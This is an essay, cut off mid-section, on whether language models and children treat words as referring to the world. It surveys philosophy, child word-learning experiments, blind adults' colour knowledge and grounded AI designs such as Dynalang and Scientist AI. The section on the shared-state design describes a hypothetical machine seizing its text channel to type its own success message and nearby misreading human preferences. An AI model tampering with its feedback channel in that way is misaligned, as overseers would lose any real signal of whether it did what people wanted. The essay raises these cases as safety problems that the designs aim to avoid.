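For Brandom, people may first discover that a report is false when it conflicts with another. Bruno looks out of his window in Lima and says that the streets are dry, which puts Ana's report of rain in doubt. If nobody in Lima had looked outside, nothing would have conflicted with her report, but it would still have been false. Brandom can accept this because he says that the correct inferences about electrons depend on what electrons are like as well as on what people endorse. Arai and Tsugawa instead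 propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, partly because human feedback shapes the models' answers. On a simple version of that theory, a report of rain would be true on a dry day if everyone accepted it.

Truth raises a further difficulty for inferentialists, since a good inference never leads from a true claim to an untrue one. Most philosophers use truth to explain what makes an inference good. Brandom instead starts with the practice of treating some inferences as good and others as bad, and explains truth as what the good ones preserve. But it is hard to say why "It is raining, so the streets are getting wet" is better than "It is raining, so the streets are drying out" without mentioning what rain does to streets. Even if inference comes first in the explanation, which inferences are good depends partly on the world. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large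 language models*, likewise concludes that inferentialism has to ground meanings in some interaction with the world.

Wittgenstein's approach handles the false report most easily, because the game of reporting the weather includes looking at the sky and withdrawing a report that turns out to be wrong. But this makes reporting unlike fetching slabs, because a player must be able to treat a report as true or false to play the reporting game properly.

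### Would taking words as representing still help?

Most of these positions are compatible with the weak claim. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, and expect that machines would gain a richer understanding by perceiving and acting in surroundings like ours. Brandom's human observer can defend or withdraw a colour report, which the parrot can't do. Even Rapaport's internal version is compatible with the weak claim, because taking a word to stand for something may be part of the word's internal role.

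Barenholtz's position conflicts with both claims. If language never describes reality, no speaker can gain anything by assuming that it does. In the subtitle of his February 2026 essay *The End of the World (Models)*, Barenholtz calls the internal map an illusion. He could still explain how a machine with a camera rejects a false weather report. The picture of dry streets would be one more input, and the most likely continuation of the report and the picture together would be "No, it isn't."

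That might work for dry streets, but other cases are harder. If the camera showed a film crew spraying water over an actor in Lima, the machine would have to work out that the street was wet, that it was not raining, and that the actor's line about the rain was false of the city but true in the film. It could conceivably do this by continuing sequences. But if researchers found that it did so using an internal state that tracked the weather separately from the words and pictures, Barenholtz would have to explain why that state was not a map.

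## How children and blind adults take words

Theories such as Brandom's and Barenholtz's make claims about people as well as machines, and psychologists can test the claims about people. When a parent points at a dog and says "dog", the child could learn that "dog" is a name for dogs, or only that the sound tends to go with them, as barking does. Either way, the child would look at the dog on hearing the word. Researchers have therefore designed situations in which a child who has learned a name should behave differently from one who has learned an association.

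### A whisk and a picture of a whisk

Preissler and Carey (2004), in *Do Both Pictures and Words Function as Symbols*, used a small black-and-white drawing to teach 20 two-year-olds the word "whisk", which none of them knew. The experimenter named the drawing and asked the child to pick it out from other pictures, so each child heard the word paired with the drawing at least five times. She then put the drawing next to a real whisk, which the child had not seen before, and asked, "Can you show me a whisk?"

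A child who had only associated the word with the drawing should choose the drawing, or perhaps both items, because they look alike. No child chose the drawing alone; eleven chose only the real whisk, and nine chose both. One child held up the whisk and said "This is a whisk", then held up the drawing and said it was a picture of a whisk.

Preissler and Carey tested whether the children simply preferred real objects. They offered another 20 two-year-olds the drawing and an unfamiliar kitchen gadget, a garbage disposal crusher, and asked for a whisk. All 17 who gave a clear answer chose the drawing. Preissler and Carey also tested whether the children preferred whichever whisk was new to them. They taught a third group the word "ziff" using the real crusher, then showed them a new drawing of it. No child chose the drawing alone.

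| Children | Learned the word from | Chose picture alone | Chose object alone | Chose both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 two-year-olds | Picture of a whisk | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| 20 two-year-olds | Picture of a whisk | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| 20 two-year-olds | Real crusher ("ziff") | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| 15 children aged 18 months (5 gave no clear answer) | Picture of a whisk | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 15 autistic children, average age 8.6 years | Picture of a whisk | 6 | 2 | 7 |

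Choosing both items fits either theory, since people often call a picture of a whisk "a whisk". The main evidence is that, of the 50 toddlers who learned the word from the picture and gave a clear answer, 25 chose only the real whisk, even though they had never heard the word used with it.

The experiment shows less about whether toddlers can treat a symbol as a report of how things are. In an earlier study by Judy DeLoache and Nancy Burns, an experimenter pointed to a couch in a photograph of a room and said a toy was hidden under it. Children aged 30 months could use this to find the toy in the real room, but those aged 24 months could not. Preissler and Carey suggest that a picture of a kind of thing may be easier to understand than a picture of a particular room at a particular time. A weather report is more like the photograph, because it is about a particular place and time.

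### When the word stays with the picture

The autistic children in the table took part in a pilot study. Seven of them had used the Picture Exchange Communication System, in which a child asks for something by handing over a picture of it. Four of those seven chose the drawing alone, compared with two of the other eight.

In *Associative learning of pictures and words by low-functioning children with autism*, Preissler (2008) followed this up by comparing autistic children who had cognitive difficulties with typically developing children who understood a similar amount of language. The autistic children again tended to connect "whisk" with the picture rather than the object. Further experiments ruled out a general preference for pictures and a habit of repeating earlier choices as explanations. Preissler concluded that these children were learning by association and had difficulty understanding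 pictures as symbols.

The conclusion does not extend to all autistic children, and it may depend on the materials. *The Relationship Between Iconicity and Referential Understanding of Pictures* (Hartley and Allen, 2012) raises the possibility that a picture's realism affects whether autistic children understand what it stands for. But the results do show that the whisk test can detect an associative pattern. They also give some support to the weak claim, because a child who takes "whisk" as a name can apply it to a real whisk after seeing only a drawing. Hartley and Allen say that children who learn by association have trouble extending labels this way.

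The same results pose a problem for the strong claim. A child who hands over a card with a picture of a biscuit and gets a biscuit seems to have asked for one. If the child has learned only that the card leads to biscuits, but still uses it meaningfully, the strong claim needs an exception for such symbols, and probably for words used in the same way. A defender could deny that the request is meaningful, or argue that the child does take the card to stand for biscuits. A single choice between a drawing and a whisk cannot show whether a particular child takes the card that way.

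### Following the speaker's eyes

In *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference*, Dare Baldwin (1993) tested whether infants would link a new word to the toy they were looking at even when the experimenter was naming a different one. The 48 infants were in three groups, aged 14–15, 16–17 and 18–19 months. Sometimes the experimenter looked at the toy an infant was already looking at and named it. At other times she looked at a different toy and named that one. She later asked half of the infants questions such as "Where's the peri?" and asked the other half which toy they liked, to check whether the first half were simply choosing their favourites.

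Baldwin tested whether infants attach a new word to whatever they are looking at by having an experimenter look at one toy and name it while the infant looked at another. The 18- and 19-month-olds took the word to name the experimenter's toy. The younger groups did not, and the youngest infants failed to learn the words reliably even when the experimenter named the toy they were looking at. In a version Preissler and Carey describe, the experimenter said "Look, it's a modi" while peering into a bucket. The infants looked to see what she was staring at and took the word to apply to the thing in the bucket.

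One reply is that the speaker's gaze simply redirects the infant's attention, and the infant then associates the word with whatever they see there. Infants could learn to follow people's eyes because they often find something interesting when they do.

A 1996 experiment by Baldwin and colleagues is harder to explain this way. Infants heard a new word while they were examining a single new toy. They learned the word when the speaker sat in view and was looking at the toy, but not when the speaker sat out of sight, although the word and the toy occurred together just as often. An associative theorist could say that infants have learned to ignore speech from people they can't see, since it is rarely about what is in front of the infant. But an infant who sorts speech by whether it is about the toy is already doing much of what defenders of reference have in mind.

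According to Luchkina and Waxman (2021), the strongest evidence of reference would come from words for absent things, as in "Mommy is at the store." Parise and Csibra (2012), in *Electrophysiological Evidence for the Understanding of Maternal Speech by 9-Month-Old Infants*, came close to testing this. A mother named an object, and then an object appeared from behind a screen. The infants' brains responded differently when the object did not match the word. This suggests the word had brought something to mind before the object appeared. But an infant who had only learned to expect a ball after the sound "ball" might also react to a shoe.

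### Does early word learning need more than association?

Waxman and Gelman (2009), in *Early word-learning entails reference, not merely associations*, used findings from children between six months and four years old to argue against purely associative accounts. They made four claims:

1. Words refer to things and are not merely associated with them.
2. Word meanings include abstract ideas such as intention and cause, as well as how things look and sound.
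3. Different kinds of word go with different kinds of concept, as nouns do with categories of objects and verbs with events.
4. Words also get their meaning from the rest of the language and from social life.

In one of their examples, infants see several red apples and hear a new word. They take the word to mean apples if it is a noun and red if it is an adjective. The sound and the apples occur together equally often in both cases, so simply counting how often they do cannot explain the difference. A more elaborate associative theory could explain it if infants have learned that words in a noun's position usually go with kinds of object.

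The psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky offered an associative explanation of the whisk experiment. By 18 months, children have heard many more nouns when solid objects were present than when pictures were. He argued that it is therefore not surprising that five or so pairings with a drawing fail to override this earlier learning. Preissler and Carey had acknowledged this possibility, though they thought Baldwin's results counted against it.

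The pilot results from autistic children fit Sloutsky's explanation in one respect, because those who had used picture cards were more likely to choose the drawing alone. But with only seven children in one group and eight in the other, the difference could easily be chance. Sloutsky also has to explain why two children chose the drawing alone without picture-card training, since they too had presumably heard nouns in the presence of solid objects for years.

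Sloutsky also objected that saying "words refer" only names what needs explaining. He thought words might start out as features of objects, like their colour or shape, and come to refer only later. Gelman and Waxman (2009) replied that he had not shown how children's theories about the world could develop from associations alone. They thought infants begin with simple theories, such as those about agency and physical causes, and use them to interpret the associations they notice. Neither side had a full account of how reference begins. The age differences Baldwin found are compatible with a gradual change, but they don't show that the youngest infants treated words as features, because those infants had not reliably learned the words.

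### Learning across many occasions

Associative theorists have a good explanation of how children learn what a new word picks out when several things are in view. Suppose a child hears "ball" with a ball and a dog in view, and later with a ball and a cup in view. Neither occasion alone settles what "ball" goes with, but the ball is the only thing present both times. Psychologists call learning from such overlaps cross-situational learning. *Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning* explains that, on such accounts, children need not work out what a word refers to on any single occasion. *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds* reports that by 12 months infants can link words to eye-catching things that occur with them, and that more frequent pairings produce stronger links.

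Other accounts emphasise attention. In 1996, Linda Smith, Susan Jones and Barbara Landau proposed that children learn to attend automatically to an object's shape when they hear somebody name it, because objects that share a name often share a shape. A child would then apply "cup" to a new cup without reasoning about what speakers mean. *What does it take to learn a word* describes a shift in the field's focus from specialised word-learning abilities to what simple mechanisms can achieve with rich input.

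Cross-situational learning is better at separating a ball from a dog, which don't always appear together, than at separating Quine's rabbit from its parts, which are present whenever the rabbit is. It also doesn't show whether the child has learned the word as a name for balls or only as a sound that reliably accompanies them, because the same pairings could produce either.

### One child's view of the world

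In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much language could be learned by association from a real child's experience. A boy wore a head-mounted camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking life, which gave them 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

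One neural network turned each frame into a vector, and another did the same for each utterance. Training moved the vectors of a frame and an utterance closer together if the two had occurred at the same time, and further apart if they had not. The training data had no labels showing which object a word named.

The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four images, and counted the image whose vector was closest to the word's as its choice. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 common categories, compared with 25% for guessing. A version trained on randomly shuffled pairs of frames and utterances scored only 26.7%, so the model's success depended on which words and sights occurred together. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images with text from the web, scored 66.7%.

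The model did much worse on photographs of single objects against a white background, scoring 34.7% on 64 categories. It also confused "hand" with sand, because people mostly mentioned the boy's hands while he was playing in sand. The model learned from still frames and written transcripts, so it missed movement and tone of voice. It could not move, ask a question or choose where to look, though it benefited indirectly from the boy's choices. Vong and colleagues say that their work did not address links between words and people's beliefs or intentions.

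In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake (2026) repeated the experiment with over 500 hours of video from three children, including the same boy, and trained separate models on each child's recordings. On 41 categories, the best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. On objects against white backgrounds, the models scored about 36–37% for the boy in the original study and 28–30% for the other two children. The child whose models did worst on the 41 categories often heard her parents discuss things that were not in view, and such talk is mostly noise for a model that learns from what words and sights occur together.

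These models show that ordinary experience contains enough regularity for a simple learner to match many common nouns with pictures, but not that children learn this way. The tests cannot be used to distinguish treating a word as a name from associating it with a picture. The models are given only images of whisks, so they never have to distinguish a whisk from a picture of one. Unlike Baldwin's older infants, they also have no special way of using a speaker's gaze to find out what a word is about.

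### Colour words without sight

Bloom (2001) notes that blind children learn words. Those blind from birth do so without the sights that the head-camera model relied on. In 1690, however, the philosopher John Locke told of a blind man who had studied hard to understand colours and said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that no description could give someone the idea of a colour they had never seen.

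Words for seeing can be useful to a blind child. In a 1985 book, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, who was blind and used the word "look" from an early age. For her, looking meant finding out about something with her hands. When told to look up, she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back. When told to touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it without exploring it.

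Colour is a harder test, because touch and hearing do not reveal it. Since the 1970s, researchers have asked blind adults how similar pairs of named colours are. On average, their answers arrange the colours roughly as sighted people's do, with orange between red and yellow, for example. But blind people's answers vary more from person to person than sighted people's do.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed on everything except colour.

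Colour produced the most disagreement, even though sighted people found it the easiest feature to describe. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. The researchers concluded that blind people often infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. They might reason, for instance, that a bat has the texture of a mouse and the shape of a bird.

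In a 2021 study, Kim, Bedny and two colleagues asked blind and sighted adults about the colours of objects. Blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match in colour than two cars. They gave similar explanations, and also reasoned alike about invented objects. The blind participants therefore knew more than which colour words go with which nouns, since a list of such pairs could not cover objects the researchers had made up.

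Some differences between blind and sighted people remain even when both know the facts. Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill (2007) asked blind and sighted people which of three items was the odd one out. Colour influenced sighted people's choices among fruits and vegetables, but not blind people's, even when they knew the items' colours. The groups did not differ in this way when judging household objects. Sight seems to affect both what people know about colour and how readily they use it to compare things.

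All of this is consistent with a blind person's "red" referring to red. A blind person who wrongly calls a shirt red has made a mistake about the shirt, and a sighted friend can correct it. Putnam's division of linguistic labour would explain how the word can refer to a colour that the speaker cannot identify. According to the studies, blind speakers also understand a good deal about how colour works.

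These cases show that people who lack a sense, such as sight, can still use words that refer, but they don't show that text alone would be enough. Blind adults learn about shape and size from both touch and conversation, and comparing them with sighted adults cannot separate the two. Colour comes closer to isolating what people learn from language, but blind people still draw on their knowledge of objects they have handled, heard or smelled. They can also ask which shirt is red, pick it up and find out from other people whether they chose correctly. Mandelkern and Linzen's Izzy, an imaginary man who has only a screen of text, is much closer to a text-trained model than these real people are.

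## Designs for a machine that reads words as being about the world

Blind people can find out from others when they have misused a colour word. An engineer who wants a machine to learn words in a similar way has to decide what each word connects to inside the machine, and how the machine can detect a wrong connection. Researchers have proposed several designs and built working versions of some.

### One internal state for words and sights

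An engineer can easily give a machine a crude goal in words by attaching a camera to a program that captions images and rewarding the machine whenever the caption contains "cat". The machine will then look for cats, but a poster of a cat will earn it the same reward. Similarly, an image classifier that recognises dogs by the texture of their fur may miss a hairless dog and mistake a fur rug for a dog.

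One proposal from AI safety research tries to give a machine the concepts that people have words for:

1. An encoder turns images and other sensor readings into an internal state, a list of numbers that describes the machine's surroundings. A decoder turns such states back into readings.
2. A second encoder turns descriptive sentences into states of the same kind, and a second decoder turns states into sentences.
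3. The machine trains on large amounts of sensor data and text separately, then on a smaller number of scenes paired with sentences that describe them.
4. A person states a goal in a sentence. The machine encodes the sentence and chooses actions that it expects to bring about a matching state of the world.

Sentences connect to the machine's estimate of its surroundings, not to raw images, so "The cup is in the cupboard" can match that estimate even when the door hides the cup.

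Text and sensor data share these states but not their dynamics, the rules for what comes next. A falling glass soon breaks, but the sentence "The glass is falling" may be followed by one about who dropped it. A machine that used the same rules for both might predict that events will happen in the order a story would tell them.

The main difficulty comes from the sentences paired with scenes. Suppose a typist labels 1,000 scenes and gets ten of them wrong. A machine that takes every label to be a true description will predict 990 of them. A machine that models the typist, including the mistakes the typist makes when tired, may also predict some of the other ten, so training favours it. The most accurate theory of the labels is that they are whatever the typist types. Even if the typist never made a mistake, both theories would predict the labels equally well, so the labels would give the machine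 no basis for choosing between them.

How a machine interprets a label matters once it acts to obtain a particular one. If it takes "You did what we wanted" to describe the world, it has to do what people wanted, but if it takes the sentence to be an output of the keyboard, it can succeed by seizing the keyboard and typing the sentence itself. Changing the goal to "Human values are satisfied" doesn't help, because that sentence comes from the same keyboard.

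The scheme's designer has a partial answer. Training on unpaired text and sensor data rewards the machine for finding patterns that language and the world share. Under those patterns, a world in which the machine has seized its text channel matches a sentence such as "A swarm of nanomachines is protecting the text channel", not "Human values are highly satisfied". Paired sentences would still help, because the unpaired data might allow several ways of matching words to states, and a few pairs could show which one people intend.

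The answer is only partial because, with enough data and computing power, the machine would also learn from unpaired training that text comes from a physical channel. It would then know both what sentences normally describe and how they reach it, and the scheme doesn't guarantee that its goal would depend on what they describe. Searching hard for the state that best matches a sentence is also risky, because the search may find a state that fits the machine's encoding of "a fulfilling future" very well but that nobody would want to live in.

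### Learning meaning from what the speaker says about it

Another proposal treats speakers as authorities on what their own words mean. A program called the interpreter has beliefs about the world and separate beliefs about which utterances mean which propositions. It starts with several hypotheses about what a speaker's utterances mean. When the speaker comments on what their own words mean, the program favours the hypotheses that make those comments true.

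In a small example, the interpreter has heard two utterances in an unknown language and gives two hypotheses, A and B, a probability of 50% each.

| Utterance | Meaning under A | Meaning under B |
|---|---|---|
| First | "It's cold" (90%) or nothing (10%) | "It's raining" (90%) or nothing (10%) |
| Second | "When I describe local conditions, I am always right" (80%) or nothing (20%) | "When I describe local conditions, I am right 60% of the time" (80%) or nothing (20%) |

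From its other evidence, the interpreter thinks there is a 10% chance that it is cold and a 30% chance that it is raining. To score a hypothesis, it takes the meaning of one utterance from that hypothesis and the meaning of the other from the average of all the hypotheses. On average, the second utterance has a probability of 0.4 of claiming perfect reliability, 0.4 of claiming 60% reliability and 0.2 of meaning nothing. The score of A on the first utterance is therefore

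0.1 + 0.9 × 0.408 ≈ 0.467

The opening 0.1 covers the case in which the first utterance means nothing and so can't conflict with anything. Otherwise it means that it's cold, and 0.408 is how well that fits the second utterance on average. If the second utterance means nothing, the fit is perfect, which adds 0.2. If the speaker claims to be perfectly reliable, the two fit only if it is cold, which adds 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the speaker claims to be right 60% of the time, the fit is 0.6 if it is cold and 0.4 if it isn't, which averages 0.42 and adds 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.168.

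A similar calculation gives A a score of 0.424 on the second utterance, and the product of its two scores is 0.198. B scores 0.554 and 0.597, with a product of 0.330. After the interpreter multiplies these products by the starting probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one, A has a probability of about 37% and B about 63%. B scores higher because rain is more likely than cold, and because a claim of 60% reliability is easier to meet than a claim of perfect reliability.

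The interpreter then recalculates the average and repeats the process, which moves the probabilities to 28% and 72%. Further rounds bring it close to certainty about B. That seems far too confident after two utterances, especially because ordinary Bayesian reasoning would count each only once. The proposal's designer replies that the example treats the two utterances as everything the speaker will ever say. An interpreter that expected to hear more would average over the possible continuations.

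A critic raised a more serious objection. If the interpreter favours readings that make the speaker right, it could take every utterance to mean something always true, such as "2 + 2 = 4". The designer replied that the rule only requires the speaker's remarks about meaning to be true, so a speaker can still be wrong about the weather. An interpreter could get around this rule by deciding that the speaker never makes remarks about meaning. The designer answered that the interpreter never scores a hypothesis alone, so if sensible hypotheses have most of the starting probability, they also affect the score of a silly one.

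The numbers in the example do not support this. Suppose a third hypothesis agrees with B about the second utterance but replaces "It's raining" with "2 + 2 = 4". Even if its starting probability is too small to affect the average, its score is 0.856 × 0.597, or about 0.51. A hypothesis that agrees with B about the first utterance but takes the second to be meaningless noise scores about 0.55. Both scores are higher than B's 0.33. The speaker could add, "When I said that, I was talking about the weather", which would be false if the first utterance was about arithmetic. But unless the interpreter already had some idea of what this remark meant, it could treat the remark as noise too. The designer accepts that the method works only if the starting hypotheses are close enough to the truth.

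The proposal also assumes that the interpreter's initial beliefs about rain are in fact about rain. It explains how a machine might translate someone's words into its own terms, but it needs something like Demski's teleosemantics to explain how those terms are about rain.

### Words that point to variables

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. They conclude that babies must do nearly all the work of picking out possible referents before they hear the word.

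Suppose a child's eyes supply a million bits of information, and a new word could stand for any rule that sorts possible inputs into those the word applies to and those it doesn't. There are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible inputs, and a rule has to give an answer for each. If every example settles one answer, the child would need 2 to the power of 1,000,000 examples to be sure of the rule. That number has more than 300,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. A toddler who hears "cow" once or twice and then points correctly at another cow must already favor some of these rules over others.

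The argument is compatible with endless possible meanings, as long as children and adults find the same few most likely. For example, someone who hears "Meet me on the moon" thinks of the Earth's moon, although the galaxy contains countless others.

On this approach, words point to latent variables, quantities that a model can't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. A sentence gives values to some of these variables. "The fox jumped", for example, sets a variable for the fox's movement to "jumping". A listener who takes the rain reporter literally sets the weather to "rain", which makes the probability of rain 1. A listener who instead updates on the fact that the reporter said "rain" gives rain a probability of 0.79. The approach needs both kinds of update, but a critic noted that it assumes the difference between them and doesn't explain why some of what a listener infers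 counts as the sentence's literal meaning.

Two people can understand each other only if their variables correspond. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when this must happen. Imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about *X*₂ from *X*₁, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
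- **Redundancy.** Either set of observations is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas is a good example. Someone can find it from any large portion of the gas, and once they know it, they can't learn anything more about one portion from the details of a distant one.

If Λ meets both conditions, any variable that Bob uses to explain the connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂ contains enough information to work out Λ. Everything the two sets of observations have in common must pass through Bob's variable, and they have Λ in common. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if Λ can be worked out from each of them. If the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem still holds approximately.

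In one small demonstration, a program sorted about 150 iris flowers into groups by the size of their petals and sepals, then sorted them again from a different starting point. The uncertainty about a flower's group was about 1.57 bits in each run. Knowing its group in one run reduced the uncertainty about its group in the other to about 0.22 bits.

The theorem also applies to the town with many independent rain reporters. If someone divides 200 reporters into two equal groups, the majority in either group almost always reveals the weather, and the weather explains why the groups agree, so the weather is very nearly a natural latent. Any system that explains the agreement must have a variable that contains almost all the information about the weather. But in the town where reporters copy an official bulletin, the bulletin plays the same role and the transcripts look the same. The theorem guarantees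 that two systems can translate each other's variables, but not that the variables are about the weather.

The approach also requires both observers to make the same predictions and divide their observations in the same way, and many sets of observations have no natural latent. A more speculative version treats nouns as clusters of shapes and verbs as clusters of movements. This works reasonably well for a falling teacup, but it doesn't yet cover adjectives or things that change shape.

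### Goals about things nobody observes directly

Most human goals concern latent variables too. Parents want their children to be happy, not just to look happy, and someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living well, even if they never learn whether it is true. An AI meant to help with such goals must identify what in its own model corresponds to "happy" and "my friend" in the person's model. AI safety researchers call this the pointers problem.

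Suppose an AI shows people pictures from many possible futures and asks which they prefer. Some of those futures include a genocide in a distant country. People rank a future low when its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they don't notice the other genocides. The AI might conclude that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news. It would be mistaking people's estimate of how good a future is for the thing they care about, much as the machine with the keyboard might mistake a message about success for success.

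A human concept may also correspond to nothing in the world. Somebody may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be at peace, but an accurate model of the world contains no ghosts for the AI to help. The AI could use the person's own model instead, but would then make worse predictions. One response is that no general rule for matching a person's model to the AI's can settle such cases, because people have views about how to revise their goals when something they care about turns out not to exist. If so, the AI would have to learn those views as well.

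### Learning language by predicting what comes next

Most of the designs so far have not been built, but Lin, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Model the World With Language*, built and tested an agent called Dynalang. It learned how sentences related to its surroundings by predicting what it would observe. They gave the example of a person who tells a household robot, "I put the bowls away." If the robot is tidying up, it should move on to something else, but if it is serving dinner, it should fetch the bowls from the cupboard. The sentence doesn't correspond to any one action, but in both cases it helps the robot predict where the bowls are.

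At each step, Dynalang received an image and one token of text, compressed them into an internal state, and predicted the next state from that state and its action. Training also made it reconstruct the image and text from the state, and estimate its reward. Keeping track of the sentence "the bottle is in the living room" could help it predict seeing a bottle there later, so training strengthened the link between the sentence and the sight of the bottle. Dynalang then learned how to act by practising on sequences of future states that its model generated.

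Lin and colleagues tested it in four simulated settings:

- **HomeGrid** was a simple house with 38 tasks, such as finding objects and opening bins. Hints told the agent where things were, how to open a bin or when to turn around. Dynalang scored higher with every type of hint, while R2D2, an agent that learned actions directly, did worse as the language became more varied.
- **Messenger** was a game in which the agent had to carry a message past enemies, using a written manual that described each character. On the hardest level, only Dynalang made much progress in training.
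- **Navigation** used scans of real homes and 10,819 written instructions. Dynalang followed far more of them than R2D2 but did not match specialised systems.
- **LangRoom** asked questions such as "what color is the ball?" Dynalang learned to walk over to the ball, look at it and produce the answer.

Lin and colleagues also trained Dynalang on two million short stories, without images, before it played Messenger. This improved its results, so learning to model text can help an agent that later learns to act.

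These simulations are small, and the HomeGrid and Messenger comparisons used only two training runs per method. Still, the simulations show that an agent can learn useful links between sentences and its surroundings without anyone labelling what the sentences mean. But a script wrote the HomeGrid hints to be helpful, so Dynalang never had to handle lies. It could have treated "the bottle is in the living room" like a bell that rings when a bottle is there. Dynalang also used the same dynamics for text and images, which the shared-state scheme was designed to avoid.

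### What has followed Dynalang

Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, retrained Dynalang and tested it on Messenger games it had not seen, and it won almost none. They suspected that Dynalang had no explicit way to connect a sentence to the character described.

LED-WM links the sentences in a game's manual to the characters they describe. The game Messenger shows each character as a symbol on a grid, and its manual contains one sentence about each, such as "The ferry chasing you is an enemy". LED-WM compares each symbol's identity and movements with every sentence, gives most weight to the best match, and places the resulting information at the symbol's position on the grid. It won every unseen game on the easiest level and about 35% on the hardest.

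On the middle level, LED-WM won about 52% of games, compared with 76% for a system designed to ignore accidental links between characters and roles. The training games on that level always had one character that chased, one that fled and one that stood still, while the test games used other combinations. When the test games kept the same combination of movements, LED-WM won 97%. Matching sentences to things therefore seems to help, though it doesn't remove the need to learn how those things can behave. The comparison with Dynalang doesn't isolate the effect of matching, because Nguyen and Lee also changed other parts of the model. The designers also built in the assumption that sentences are about characters, so LED-WM didn't have to learn it.

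Other researchers have moved from small games to robots and realistic video. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats Dynalang as the foundation of this work. It also describes LUMOS, which learned skills in an imagined world and then carried them out on physical robots, though less than 1% of its data had language labels. In *Tiresias*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) combined 15 datasets from navigation, robotics, games and driving, with 428,961 instructions. Their agent proposes 128 possible movements from the instruction alone, shortlists eight, generates a video of what each would lead to and picks the best. On a scale that combines reaching the goal with following the right path, it scored 63 on data from familiar sources and 51 on data from new ones.

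In *Tiresias*, however, people use language only to give the agent instructions. An instruction such as "Stop at the white door" can't be false, so the agent never has to decide whether to believe what it reads. People can say fewer kinds of things to this agent than they could to Dynalang, though the range of environments has grown.

A separate line of work uses no images. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained from the start to predict how seven kinds of environment respond to an agent's actions. As *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) explains, language agents of this sort represent states and observations as text. This works well for a command line, where the agent has to deal with the text on the screen itself, but less well for a weather report, where the model's description of the weather and a visitor's claim about it are both text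 unless something marks the difference.

### Recording claims separately from facts

Scientist AI, a design that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, centers on marking the difference between a statement being true and someone making it. An earlier account of the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), explains that what matters is whether the statement is true, not whether someone would make it.

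Before training, software would convert most text into records of who claimed what, and when. Only measurements, computed results and proven statements would appear as facts. The rain reporter's call would enter the data as "the reporter said on Tuesday that it was raining", and a rain gauge's reading as "3 mm of rain fell on Tuesday". If the gauge was broken on Wednesday, whether it rained that day would be a latent variable. The system would estimate it from the reporter's claim and its other information, including how reliable the reporter had been.

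Bengio and colleagues also deal with the tampered channel. They would train the system to explain a fixed set of data and never reward it for the consequences of its predictions, so it would gain nothing by seizing a keyboard. They argue that this training would therefore be unlikely to produce a dangerous system, although people could still misuse the system's predictions or build an agent around it.

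The design isn't complete. Bengio and colleagues state what the conversion software must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Deciding what counts as a measurement will sometimes be hard, since a weather station's log is also text from a source that can fail. Writing a sentence in the form reserved for facts also doesn't determine what the sentence means. Bengio and colleagues say its meaning has to come from the broader pattern of evidence, so the system could still learn to treat "It rained on Wednesday" as a statement about what most people would report.

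### A checklist

Between them, the designs suggest four requirements for a machine that reads a sentence as a claim about the world.

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it | Where the designs provide it |
|---|---|---|
| A world state separate from the text | A false report has nothing to conflict with | The shared-state scheme, the interpreter and Scientist AI; Dynalang combines the two |
| A model of the speaker | The machine cannot tell a liar from someone who is mistaken | The interpreter and Scientist AI |
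| Room for error | The machine can always find a reading that makes the speaker right | Scientist AI, and the interpreter if its starting hypotheses are good |
| Correction from outside the text | The machine's beliefs can drift towards whatever people write | Sensors in the shared-state scheme, images and rewards in Dynalang, measurements in Scientist AI |

The machine must also have nothing to gain by controlling the source that corrects it. A camera is no better a source of correction than a keyboard if the machine receives a reward for a certain picture and can hold a photograph in front of the lens.

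Researchers could test several of these requirements by adding two speakers to HomeGrid, based on the sharp-eyed liar and the honest reporter with poor eyesight. Both would be wrong about one bottle in ten, the liar by choice and the honest speaker because of an old list. If an agent with a model of the speakers saw both receive an up-to-date list, its trust should increase in the honest speaker but not in the liar.

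## What experiments find inside language models

Scientist AI and the other designs give a machine a separate place to record the state of the world. Developers don't set aside any part of an ordinary language model for this. If the model keeps track of anything outside the text, it does so in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text, and researchers have to search those numbers to find it.

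### How a probe works

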